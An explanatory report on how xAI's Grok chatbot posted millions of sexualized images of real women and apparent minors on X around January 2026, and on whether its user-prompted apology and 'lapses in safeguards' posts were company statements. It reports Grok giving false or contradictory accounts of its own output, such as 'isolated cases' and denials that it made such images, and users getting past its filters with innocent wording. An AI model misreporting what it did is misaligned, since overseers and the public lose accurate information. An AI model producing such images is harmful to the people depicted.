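# Grok's chatbot-written apology of January 2026 and whether a chatbot can speak for its developer

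## What is Grok, and what had it done by January 2026?

Grok is a chatbot, a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in November 2023. It is best known for its use on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where users can ask it questions and other people can read the answers. Around the start of 2026, X users had it make very large numbers of sexualized images from photographs of women and girls. In the first days of January, Grok's account posted an apology, at a user's request, for one such image, which showed two girls. It then posted a message about lapses in safeguards and urgent fixes. That message was also a reply to a user, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at xAI wrote or approved it. Many news reports nonetheless treated both posts as statements from xAI. Whether that was right depends partly on how Grok works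 and who runs it.

### The companies

xAI developed Grok, and X Corp. ran X, the social network where Grok was available in January 2026. Both companies had belonged to a single holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp., since March 28, 2025. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes this structure in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an inquiry under Canada's privacy law for businesses.

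The company was called xAI at the time of the apology. On February 2, 2026, a month after the posts, Musk's rocket company SpaceX became the parent of the holding company through a merger (Condon and O'Brien, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, Associated Press, 2026). The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July. In October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI, after President Trump had pressed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Its full name is now SpaceX Super Intelligence.

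### Models, prompts and system prompts

Grok uses a large language model to write its replies. During training, this kind of program processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Further training steers it toward the kind of answer its developer wants. To write a reply, it calculates from all the text it has received how probable each possible next piece is, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. This procedure produces fluent sentences whether or not they are true. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada described the output of such models as "plausible-sounding – but not necessarily factually accurate".

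A prompt is the text a user gives the chatbot. With every prompt, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that users do not ordinarily see. In May 2025 xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts. Of the other major AI companies The Verge checked for *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, only Anthropic did the same. At that time, xAI told the model to be extremely skeptical in its replies on X and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. The company's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has gone by the name SpaceXAI and offers the prompts for both the Grok assistant and "the @grok bot on X".

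The system prompts xAI published did not always match the ones Grok received. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, and a retrospective published under Grok's name blamed them partly on a line in the system prompt. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He attributed the omission to xAI's practice of updating the public copy by hand.

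Some of the published instructions are directly relevant to the images of December and January. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed for a woman suing xAI, quotes a passage under which the model, unless told otherwise, had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". The complaint also acknowledges a separate safety prompt in which xAI directed the model not to create or distribute CSAM (child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to make, hold or share in most countries), including fictional depictions. Such an instruction is part of the text the model continues from, so it makes forbidden output less likely but cannot rule it out. Developers therefore add separate filters that check incoming requests and generated images. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had such filters, some of which looked for key words such as "child".

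### Grok on X

In January 2026 people could use Grok through a chat window inside X, through a separate app and website, or through the @grok account. The chat window and the app gave private answers, which others could see only if the user shared a link. The @grok account answered publicly.

A user includes the tag "@grok" and a request in a post, often a reply to somebody else's. The model generates an answer based on the request and the thread around it. The answer then appears in the thread under Grok's name, and no employee has to look at it first. In its dealings with the commissioner, xAI described this last step as "the automatic posting of that content on the X platform" and called the account "in many ways" like any other user account. xAI operates the account and its staff have sometimes posted there too, so a post under Grok's name can be written by the model or by a person at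 the company.

Two studies have measured how people use the account. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 pairs of prompt and reply from the first twelve weeks after Grok's integration into X on March 7, 2025. Users made 79.8 percent of their requests in existing threads, and more than half of all requests sought information or asked whether a claim was true. In the sample, 76.8 percent of users called on Grok only once. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. Over the three months of the study, the account answered about 62 percent of requests. Who readers think is speaking matters more when a reply has a large audience, but half of the answers had 20 views or fewer after two days.

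Mei and colleagues also sorted the exchanges by the part Grok played in them, which was most often to supply information. Their "Platform Insider" category covers exchanges in which Grok gave detailed information about X and its users, so people were already treating the chatbot as a source on X months before anyone asked it about the images. Someone who sees one of these answers in its thread can also read the request that produced it, but a screenshot or a quotation in a news story may leave the request out.

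### The images

In March 2025, months before the scandal, xAI enabled the @grok account to generate images from written descriptions. About a month later, it added the ability to edit existing images. In July, it installed a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face of the person in the original photograph.

The commissioner says that xAI introduced an "Edit Image" button on pictures across X, including pictures other people had posted, on December 23 and 24, 2025. Clicking it took the user to Grok's website to edit the picture, and the user could then post the result on X. Berger Montague adds that from December 24 all X users could edit pictures by tagging @grok, which only paying subscribers could do before. Neither xAI nor X had a process for getting consent from the person in the picture.

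Requests to undress women and girls followed within days, and the account posted the results publicly. Some of the women were well-known performers or influencers, and others were ordinary users of the site. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), quotes one of the women, who wrote on January 5 about an image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". She then demanded that no more such pictures of her appear, so "you" evidently meant the account that had posted the image.

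xAI and X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the filters with innocent-looking words. That is probably true of many requests, but it is a weak excuse for a product open to everyone on a large social network. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI's own privacy assessment had foreseen sexual exploitation as a possible misuse and had still not considered that large numbers of users might attempt it. Nor had xAI assessed the @grok account separately. The company's reason was that the account merely offered another way to reach existing functions, whereas the commissioner thought that publishing each result to everyone in the thread made the risk a different one.

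### How many images

Grok's X account began posting far more images on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues counted the images using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The account published 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about fourteen times as many.

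Those totals cover images of every kind. To estimate how many were sexualized, the Times ran 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 through two AI models, one to find pictures containing women and another to detect sexual content. Reporters checked a selection by eye. The Times estimated that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women, and called that figure conservative.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, gave a higher estimate. (Musk sued the group in 2023 and lost in the trial court.) According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8, and sorted the sample with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded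 X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65 percent, were sexualized, which scales to about 3 million of all the images posted. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which scales to more than 23,000.

Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. Scaling up this way adds little uncertainty to the 3 million figure, because the sample held so many of those images. The figure for children rests on 101 images, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging age from a picture add to that uncertainty.

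Much of the difference between 1.8 million and 3 million comes from what each group counted. The Center included men and children, covered two more days, and counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. Its researchers did not examine the prompts or separate altered photographs of real people from images made from text alone, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes. The 3 million is therefore not a count of people whose photographs were altered against their will, and no one has published that count.

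AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an earlier study by a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, found a broadly similar pattern in more than 20,000 images, most of them from before Musk's post. Of these images, 53 percent showed people in minimal attire and 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2 percent includes young people however they were dressed, so it does not conflict with the Center's rate of about half a percent, which covers only sexualized images of children.

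The companies' own figures do little to establish the exact volume, and the commissioner took no position on it. By March 6, 2026, X Corp. had removed 126 posts in response to reports from users in Canada. xAI told the commissioner that it could not reliably produce a comparable breakdown for its separate app and website. Even the lowest outside estimate is very large for such material. Conger and colleagues note that one of the biggest forums for sexual fakes of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

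### Official reactions

Governments reacted within days. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors, and India ordered X to take corrective action and report back within 72 hours, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). The French referral came on January 2, the same day Grok's account posted its message about safeguards. Later in January, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok. Authorities in Britain, California and elsewhere opened investigations.

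## What did Grok post, and who asked for it?

Most of what news outlets quoted from Grok in early January came from its answers to individual users on X. The @grok account posted these answers over several days, beginning on December 30, 2025, and some contradict one another. The table lists the main ones, in order as far as their dates are known.

| Date | What the user asked or wrote | Claim in Grok's reply |
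|---|---|---|
| December 30 | What legal consequences could the image of the two girls have? | Making or sharing such an image is a federal crime |
| Night of December 31 to January 1 | Write a "heartfelt apology note" | The apology post: regret, a failure in safeguards, a review by xAI |
| January 1 | Had Grok generated sexualized pictures of minors? | There were "isolated cases", and improvements were under way |
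| January 2, morning | A report of more such images, from a user who had been raising the problem for days | The safeguards post: lapses found, urgent fixes under way |
| January 2 | Rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks | The same regret and the same facts, in dialect |
| January 2 | Messages from at least one other user | Grok does not make such images, and its safeguards block them |
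| Early January | Write a "defiant non-apology" | The defiant post: the complaints do not matter |
| Early January | Take the apology back (from the humorist dril) | A refusal |

### The apology post

The apology came from a conversation between Grok and an onlooker about the image of the two girls. Somebody else had requested the image, from an account that X later suspended. According to The London Economic's *Grok says ‘Meesa so sorry’ for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026), the onlooker first asked Grok to estimate the girls' ages, and Grok put them in their early to mid teens. The onlooker then asked about the legal consequences of making such a picture. On December 30 Grok replied that generating and distributing it was illegal under US federal law, and listed penalties including five to more than 20 years in prison. The onlooker then asked for an apology.

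The user asked Grok for an apology and specified its tone, but reports differ on the wording. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* gives the request as "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", while The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* says the user demanded a "sincere apology". "Heartfelt" is probably the right word, since The London Economic and Landymore's *Elon Musk After His Grok AI Did Disgusting Things to Literal Children* also use it.

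Grok replied with a short letter that opens "Dear Community" and closes "Sincerely, Grok". It begins, "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025", and gives the girls' estimated ages as 12 to 16. It says the image violated "ethical standards and potentially US laws on CSAM", calls the incident "a failure in safeguards" and adds, "I'm sorry for any harm caused". The last sentence is "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues."

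Much of this was already in the conversation. Grok had estimated the ages and discussed the law in its earlier replies, and the user had asked for an explanation of what happened. The claims that safeguards had failed and that xAI was reviewing the matter are different, because they concern the inside of the company. Reports of the conversation mention no message from xAI that could have supplied them. (Whether xAI really was reviewing anything is a separate question, which depends on what the company did.)

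There is no real dispute that Grok wrote the apology at a user's request. Some outlets that reported the post as an apology also disclosed the request. The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026) says that Grok wrote it "after a user asked for an apology". Newsweek also disclosed the request, in an article excerpted in *Incident 1329*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

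Reports put the apology on three different days. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* gives December 28, but the copy of the post embedded in the article is dated January 1, 2026. The writer seems to have confused the date of the image with the date of the apology. The Daily Beast gives Wednesday, which was December 31. That date and January 1 could both be right, because late evening on December 31 in the United States was already January 1 in London. Grok therefore most likely posted the apology on the night of December 31, American time.

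The December 28 date for the image rests largely on Grok's own text. Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children* also relied on Grok for the sequence of events, using a timeline the chatbot had produced for a user. The exchange about the law shows that the image existed by December 30, so it cannot have been made much later than December 28.

Gizmodo reported that the apology had more than five million views. Many of Grok's replies reach only a handful of people. Many of the apology's readers would have seen it without the request that prompted it.

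### Other versions of the apology

Once the apology was public, users began asking for variations, and one told Grok to write "a defiant non-apology". Techdirt found this request among the replies to the apology and reproduced the result. It has the same layout as the original, opening with "Dear Community" and closing with "Unapologetically, Grok". In between are the claim that the image is "just pixels", advice to log off for anyone who dislikes it, and a sentence about the company: "xAI is revolutionizing tech, not babysitting sensitivities".

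With that sentence, the defiant post attributes an attitude to xAI, as the apology does. The apology presents xAI as concerned enough to be conducting a review, while the defiant post presents it as seeing the complaints as a distraction from its work. Each attitude fits what the user had asked for. Anyone who accepts the apology as evidence of xAI's position would need a reason not to accept the defiant post too, and the account, format and signature don't provide one.

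Several users asked for the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a clownish *Star Wars* character who speaks a kind of broken English. One reply, which The London Economic embeds with the date January 2, begins "Meesa so sorry, community!" It still includes the date of the image, the estimated ages, the possible breach of US law and the word "failure". Unlike the request for defiance, this request changed the apology's style but not its substance.

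The well-known X joke account dril asked Grok to take the apology back, and Grok refused. The refusal is poor evidence that Grok had a settled position, because another user got the defiant post from Grok just by wording the request differently. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, described the same inconsistency across Grok's posts. Some replies were remorseful, and in many others Grok doubled down.

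### The "isolated cases" reply

On Thursday, January 1, a user asked Grok whether it had generated sexualized pictures of minors. According to The Daily Beast, its answer began, "I've reviewed recent interactions". Grok wrote that there were "isolated cases" in which users had asked for and received images of minors in minimal clothing, "like the example you referenced". The reply ended, "xAI has safeguards, but improvements are ongoing to block such requests entirely."

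CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* also dates this reply to Thursday, while Mediaite's *Musk’s Grok Says It Created Images Of ‘Minors In Minimal Clothing’* dates it to Wednesday. Time zones may explain this difference too, but a mistake is just as possible.

Unlike the apology, this reply answered a question of fact, and nobody had told Grok to sound sorry, so it reads more like the result of an inquiry. "I've reviewed recent interactions" suggests that Grok had checked its own records and found a small number of cases, but nothing published shows that it did this review. The word "isolated" is also hard to reconcile with the outside estimate of more than 23,000 such images.

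Some readers took the reply as the company's own assessment. When CBS News asked for his reaction, Stefan Turkheimer, a vice president of the American anti-sexual-violence organization RAINN, objected to "xAI saying" that the cases were isolated, which he thought minimized the harm. The word "isolated" came from a chatbot's answer to a user, though his point about the harm stands regardless of who chose it.

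The account posted another similar reply that Thursday, according to Mishra and Sriram's (2026) Reuters report, *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’*. The reply said that advanced filters and monitoring could prevent most cases, although "no system is 100% foolproof", and that xAI was prioritizing improvements and reviewing details users had sent in. So by the end of January 1, Grok had told at least three users that xAI was doing something about the problem.

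### The safeguards post

The post that did most to create the impression that the company had responded appeared on the morning of Friday, January 2. Grok was replying to a user who had reported more images of the same kind and who, according to Landymore, had spent the previous few days flagging the issue to Grok. The reply begins, "We appreciate you raising this." News outlets repeated the next sentence: "As noted, we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Grok added that CSAM is illegal and prohibited and that "xAI is committed to preventing such issues". It also linked to the CyberTipline, a website where people can report child sexual exploitation.

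Unlike the apology post, this reply was a response to a complaint, not to a request for a text in a particular style. A reader who found the thread would have seen a user alert the company to a problem and get a reply, in the company's name, saying that it was dealing with the problem, with nothing to suggest that the exchange was a game.

News reports often merged the safeguards post with the "isolated cases" reply. Mishra and Sriram's story opens with Grok saying on Friday that lapses in safeguards had resulted in "images depicting minors in minimal clothing", and the Guardian's opening sentence was very similar. The phrase about minimal clothing comes from Thursday's answer to a question, and the mention of lapses comes from Friday's answer to a complaint. Mishra and Sriram also quote the Thursday reply without the words "like the example you referenced", which would have shown that Grok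 was answering somebody. The combined version sounds like a finding about what went wrong and what it caused, which neither reply contains on its own.

Later the same Friday, Grok gave other answers that are hard to reconcile with its post admitting lapses in safeguards. The Daily Beast quotes one in which Grok denied generating any such images of children, saying that this would violate ethical guidelines and the law. Ashraf (2026), in *Grok Attributes Surge In Sexual Images To Lapse In Safeguards*, quotes another, given to a different person that afternoon: "My safeguards block such generations to prevent harm and comply with laws."

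### Who wrote the safeguards post?

Many outlets attributed the safeguards post to xAI. KnowTechie, a technology site, reported that the company was calling the problem a "lapse" and rushing to fix it. A Forbes article excerpted in the AI Incident Database refers to "what the company described as 'lapses in safeguards'". Gizmodo warned readers not to treat the same post as an official statement, because it too was a reply to a user. Ars Technica found no official acknowledgement from xAI that day.

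The post was very probably automatic. Outsiders cannot prove this without xAI's records, which should show whether the model generated the text or a person typed it. The evidence available to them is circumstantial, and some of it is stronger than the rest.

The strongest evidence that the reply was automatic is that the account normally posts replies without any employee seeing them. Usage figures for August 2025 imply roughly 600,000 such replies a day, and posts by staff are very rare. An employee is more likely to notice a complaint about child abuse images in the middle of a scandal than most other posts, so the chance that staff were involved is higher for this reply than for a random one. But the user had been writing to Grok for days, and such a user would normally get an automatic answer.

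The apology's contents also suggest that the model wrote it. In July 2025, after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI did use the @grok account to publish its own statement. Hadas Gold of CNN reported that it was a series of posts beginning "First off, we deeply apologize", in which xAI blamed a faulty update that had been active for 16 hours. In the text, which Willison reproduced, xAI wrote that it found the problem on the morning of July 8. It also described running "multiple ablations", tests in which engineers remove parts of the instructions to see what changes, and quoted the lines it held responsible. Only people with access to the system could have known these details.

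The safeguards post does not specify what the lapses were, when they began, who found them or how they would be fixed. A person who knew nothing about xAI could have written it after reading the user's complaint. But an employee writing a quick reply might also have left out these details, and a company under investigation might have preferred to omit them.

The contradictory answers on the same Friday show that xAI had not given the account a single agreed position, though a person could still have written one reply among thousands of automatic ones. KnowTechie reports that the account also told users that platforms could face civil or criminal liability if they failed to block such material once notified. A company's lawyers are unlikely to have approved that message on a day when users were publicly notifying the company.

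Reuters, CBS News, Gizmodo and The Daily Beast all asked xAI for comment and received the message "Legacy Media Lies", an automatic reply sent to anybody who wrote to the press address. Parker Molloy, a media critic, argues in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026) that this was the only corporate communication. A company that had just put out a statement would normally direct reporters to it, but an automatic reply is almost no evidence of what people at xAI had or had not written that morning.

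Some evidence suggests that staff may have written the safeguards post. They had used the account before, writing as "we". KnowTechie also reports that a member of xAI's technical staff publicly acknowledged the problem and said the team was working on "tightening" the guardrails. That statement roughly matches the post and makes its claim more believable, but it has little bearing on who wrote it. Almost any company in this position would be expected to say it was fixing the problem, and a program that produces likely continuations of a complaint would tend to generate the same sentence.

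The "we" was probably the main reason the post sounded official. Landymore called it a royal "we". It is weak evidence of a human author, because companies usually say "we" when they answer complaints, and the model had learned from many examples of this. Grok's pronouns were also inconsistent. The apology post and the "isolated cases" reply use "I" for Grok and "xAI" for the company, while the safeguards post starts with "we" and then switches to "xAI is committed". A press officer could make the same switch, so it does not prove that a machine wrote the post.

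Taken literally, "As noted" in the safeguards post means that the company had already announced the lapses, but no formal announcement from xAI before that morning has come to light. The closest known statement from a person is the employee's remark about guardrails. Grok's own earlier replies are closer in wording. The apology post had mentioned a "failure in safeguards", and the "isolated cases" reply had mentioned continuing improvements. The user had also been raising the issue with Grok for days, so "As noted" may refer to an earlier answer in that exchange. It may equally refer to nothing, since the phrase is common in this kind of letter. If it refers to one of Grok's earlier replies, the supposed company announcement was another automatic answer to a user.

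## What did the company itself say and do?

xAI seems to have published no statement of its own about the images in the first days of January. Reporters who wrote to its press address got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". The people who did speak in public were an xAI employee, Musk, and whoever runs X's Safety account, which announces how the platform enforces its rules.

### January 1 to 3

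Parsa Tajik, an xAI employee, was the first to comment. On January 1 a user complained that it was "wildly irresponsible" to promote a feature that put people in bikinis without properly blocking its use on children. Tajik replied, "Hey! Thanks for flagging. The team is looking into further tightening our gaurdrails". The exchange appears in Gold's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, and Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, names Tajik.

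A company statement is one that someone with authority wrote or approved on the company's behalf. Tajik's reply to a stranger hardly qualifies, since nothing suggests that a manager had cleared it. It does show that someone at xAI had seen a complaint and believed colleagues were dealing with it. Tajik wrote of tightening the guardrails "further", as if they were already working, and did not mention a failure.

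According to Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, Musk at first laughed at the images, and he praised the growth in X's user numbers while the images were spreading. On January 3 he wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X Safety then posted the same sentence with two words added. It also said that X acts against illegal material by removing it, permanently suspending accounts, and working with governments and law enforcement.

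That post is the earliest known company statement about the images, and it came from X, not xAI. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) describes it as an official response that came after nearly a week of backlash, blamed users and offered no apology.

X Safety posted this a day after Grok's safeguards post and did not mention lapses or urgent repairs. If someone in charge had approved Grok's post on Friday, X Safety could have repeated the admission on Saturday. The omission is evidence that nobody had approved it, but only modest evidence, because the company could have changed its mind overnight. Gold also reports, citing people working at the two companies, that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly.

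### The restrictions

xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it took two steps on January 8. It stopped the @grok account from answering requests that would produce sexualized fakes of identifiable people, and it closed image generation through the account to anyone without a paid X subscription. By Friday, January 9, Grok was telling users that they needed to subscribe, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The separate Grok app still made pictures for free.

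The subscription notice was an automatic reply, like the apology, but it reflected a company decision, and any user could check whether the notice was true by asking Grok for a picture.

Critics attacked the decision immediately. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the words "insulting" and "not effective" in its headline. A paywall reduces the number of people who can misuse a tool and makes them easier to identify, but it doesn't stop subscribers from misusing it.

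On January 14, X Safety announced that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The limit applied to all users, including paying subscribers. According to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026), X also said in the announcement that Grok would no longer generate images of real people in a state of undress "where it is illegal", which leaves out places without such a law.

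The announcement is hard to reconcile with what xAI told the commissioner. If the @grok account had refused these requests since January 8, it should not have needed another block on January 14. xAI said the later step extended the protection to the chat window in X and to the separate app and website, but X Safety's post was about the account. The first block was probably either narrower than xAI later described or easy to get around. Figures from AI Forensics, which the commissioner cites, are consistent with this. Close to 10 percent of the Grok images the group sampled on January 13 and 14 still showed people in minimal attire, down from more than half around New Year.

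They did not stop after January 14 either. The Washington Times noted several reports that the new limit was not yet working. Musk challenged users to break Grok's image moderation, and several quickly did, according to Huo Jingnan of NPR. Musk blamed lapses on "adversarial hacking". Months later, Oregon's attorney general cited further tests in which Grok still produced sexualized images in some circumstances, as Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*.

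### "Literally zero"

Earlier on January 14, Musk had posted his best-known comment on the affair, which the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reproduces. It begins, "I not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." He added that Grok makes images only when users request them and refuses to produce anything illegal.

The first sentence covers only what Musk knew about naked images. The complaints in early January were largely about children in underwear, swimwear or other sexualized clothing, including the two girls in the image that led to the apology. The sentence could be true without addressing those complaints. ForkLog reported the sentence alongside a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that looks for child abuse material online. Its analysts had found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that had allegedly been made with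 Grok.

His claim that Grok refuses anything illegal is much broader, and it conflicts with Grok's posts. In the apology post, Grok wrote that its image of the girls potentially broke US law. The company's owner contradicted that post two weeks later without withdrawing or mentioning it, which needs explaining if the post was a statement by xAI.

### What the companies told governments

Governments got more detailed answers than the public did. India's IT ministry sent X a warning on January 2. X sent a long reply about its content removal policies, but officials found that it left out what X had done about the Grok images and how it would prevent more. On January 11 the Indian news agency PTI reported that X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts.

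The closest thing to a confession from any of the companies is secondhand. PTI's *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026) relies on unnamed government sources for the admission and does not quote X making it. Those sources had an interest in showing that the ministry had won. They also left unclear which mistake they meant. X could have been conceding that the images were wrong, that it had moderated them badly, or only that its first reply was inadequate.

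Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X Corp. and xAI on January 3 and 8. In a statement quoted in The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026), the regulator said X Corp.'s replies of January 7 and 9 relied mainly on users reporting bad content and did not address the risks in the tool's design. The regulator blocked Grok on January 11 and restored access later that month, after X "confirmed" that the required measures were in place, according to the national news agency Bernama.

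The Philippines blocked Grok on January 16 and lifted the ban five days later. Officials gave different accounts of the promise that persuaded them. In Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026), the cybercrime agency says that "the Grok AI app has reached out to us" (presumably meaning xAI) and would no longer use "any content manipulation". Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) describes a pledge to disable features that could be used to create deepfakes. The country's technology department mentioned only stricter moderation and tighter limits on prompts about real people, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). xAI's own text would be needed to tell which of these commitments it made.

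AFP reported that Indonesia restored access after X Corp. gave what an official called "a written commitment containing concrete steps for service improvement and prevention of misuse". A company can promise improvements without admitting fault, and none of the reports from Malaysia, the Philippines or Indonesia mentions such an admission.

Canada's inquiry produced the fullest account. X Corp. told the commissioner that it started its "crisis protocol" on December 28, shortly after learning of the public complaints, and began working with xAI. Both companies said they immediately ran "sweeps" to find images that broke the rules, and ran more in early January. They also argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. xAI held that the person who typed the prompt was the one using the victim's personal information.

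X Corp. came closest to an admission in an internal privacy assessment that it updated in March 2026. The company wrote that the incident showed how effective its response had been "in addressing any gaps in the existing guardrails", which more or less concedes that there were gaps. X Corp. also said that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not give the starting number.

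The commissioner rejected the claim that the response was effective, because more than ten days had passed between the start of the crisis protocol and the first technical restrictions. Both companies disputed the findings and declined to suspend the image tool, but they agreed to yearly outside audits and quarterly reports on their safeguards.

### Blaming users

The companies have kept to the position X Safety took on January 3. On July 14, 2026, xAI sued one of its users over AI-generated CSAM. The newsletter Deepfake Watch headlined its story "Blame the User, Not the Bot". The A.V. Club wrote that by suing, xAI was also acknowledging that people could still make such material with Grok.

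The company's longest public statement came on November 23, 2026, under its new name, SpaceXSI, after Oregon and Virginia sued. Silverman prints most of it. The company calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says that the people who tried to make it with Grok were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It says it "acted promptly to tighten its protections" when some of these "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool "earlier this year".

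The company acknowledges that people got past its safeguards, but it blames only those people and does not apologize. Its dates also differ from the ones it gave in Canada, where it said the crisis protocol started in 2025. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the two states also dispute the earlier assurances and accuse the companies of misleading the public in January about the new limits.

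Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, welcomed the January 14 limits but said it still wanted to know "what went wrong". By October, it had not yet made a finding on X's handling of illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

### Which of Grok's claims were false?

The clearest falsehoods are from January 2, when Grok told users that it made no such images and that its safeguards blocked them. The account had already published such images, and people were complaining to it about them.

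The phrase "isolated cases" in the January 1 reply was almost certainly false too. The estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is not a fair test by itself, because it runs to January 8 and mostly covers days after the reply. But Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images in the nine days before the surge. If sexualized images of children were as common among these as in the sample behind the 23,000 estimate, about half a percent, there would have been nearly 1,600. The rate may have been lower before the surge, but even a tenth of it gives more than 150, and the surge had begun by the time Grok replied.

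The companies' reports to the CyberTipline rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January, according to the Oregon complaint that Silverman describes. Those reports are not limited to images made with Grok, so the rise only weakly supports the same conclusion.

### Which claims did later events partly bear out?

Grok's apology post ended with the statement that xAI "is reviewing to prevent future issues". The companies told the commissioner that they had been investigating since December 28. If that is true, the statement was correct. An early start date helps a company under investigation, but their account is plausible because the scandal was so public.

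The commissioner dates Grok's apology to December 28 as well, about three days too early, which makes it look like part of the company's response. December 28 is the date Grok gave for the image.

xAI was reviewing the matter, but this does not show that Grok knew about the review. After a plane crash, a stranger can write that the airline is looking into it and will nearly always be correct. The companies' account of their review became public months later, through a regulator.

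The January 2 claim, "We've identified lapses in safeguards", is less well supported. The companies had noticed a problem by then, but they described it as users defeating the safeguards, and Tajik had mentioned only further tightening. Outsiders had already identified the same weakness. According to Digital Camera World, an investigative report in May 2025 showed Grok answering requests to undress people in photographs, and the chatbot then began refusing them. Any lapse xAI found at the turn of the year was therefore at least partly one it had seen before.

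Grok's post said xAI was "urgently fixing" the lapses, but the first technical restriction that xAI reported to the commissioner came on January 8, six days later. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that Grok's account posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. According to Oregon's justice department, nearly 30 percent of the sexualized images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's study were still public a week or more after the researchers identified them.

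The claim was partly right, because fixes did come later. Staff may also have been working on them on the morning of January 2, since the companies say they ran more sweeps in early January. But "urgently" overstates the response, because the company left the feature open to everyone for six more days when it could have switched it off. Grok had also written on January 1 that improvements were under way to block such requests "entirely". That had not happened by June, when the commissioner found that the companies still had not shown their safeguards to be effective.

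### Which claims can nobody outside check?

Only xAI's records could show whether Grok "reviewed recent interactions" before it called the cases isolated, or whether xAI was "prioritizing" improvements on January 1, as another reply claimed. A company can honestly call something a priority and still assign very few people to it.

Grok's claim that xAI was "committed to preventing such issues" describes an attitude, which is even harder to verify, but some evidence contradicts it. One of Gold's sources said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok and had complained about restrictions on the image tool at a staff meeting in the weeks before the scandal. Around the time of that meeting, three people who had worked on xAI's small safety team announced they were leaving. These accounts are mostly anonymous, and xAI's safety staff could have been committed to preventing such issues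 even if Musk was reluctant.

In early January, Musk's public tone was closer to the post in which Grok dismissed the complaints than to its apology, though Grok had written both on request. Huo describes the period before January 14 as weeks of "mostly ignoring and mocking critics".

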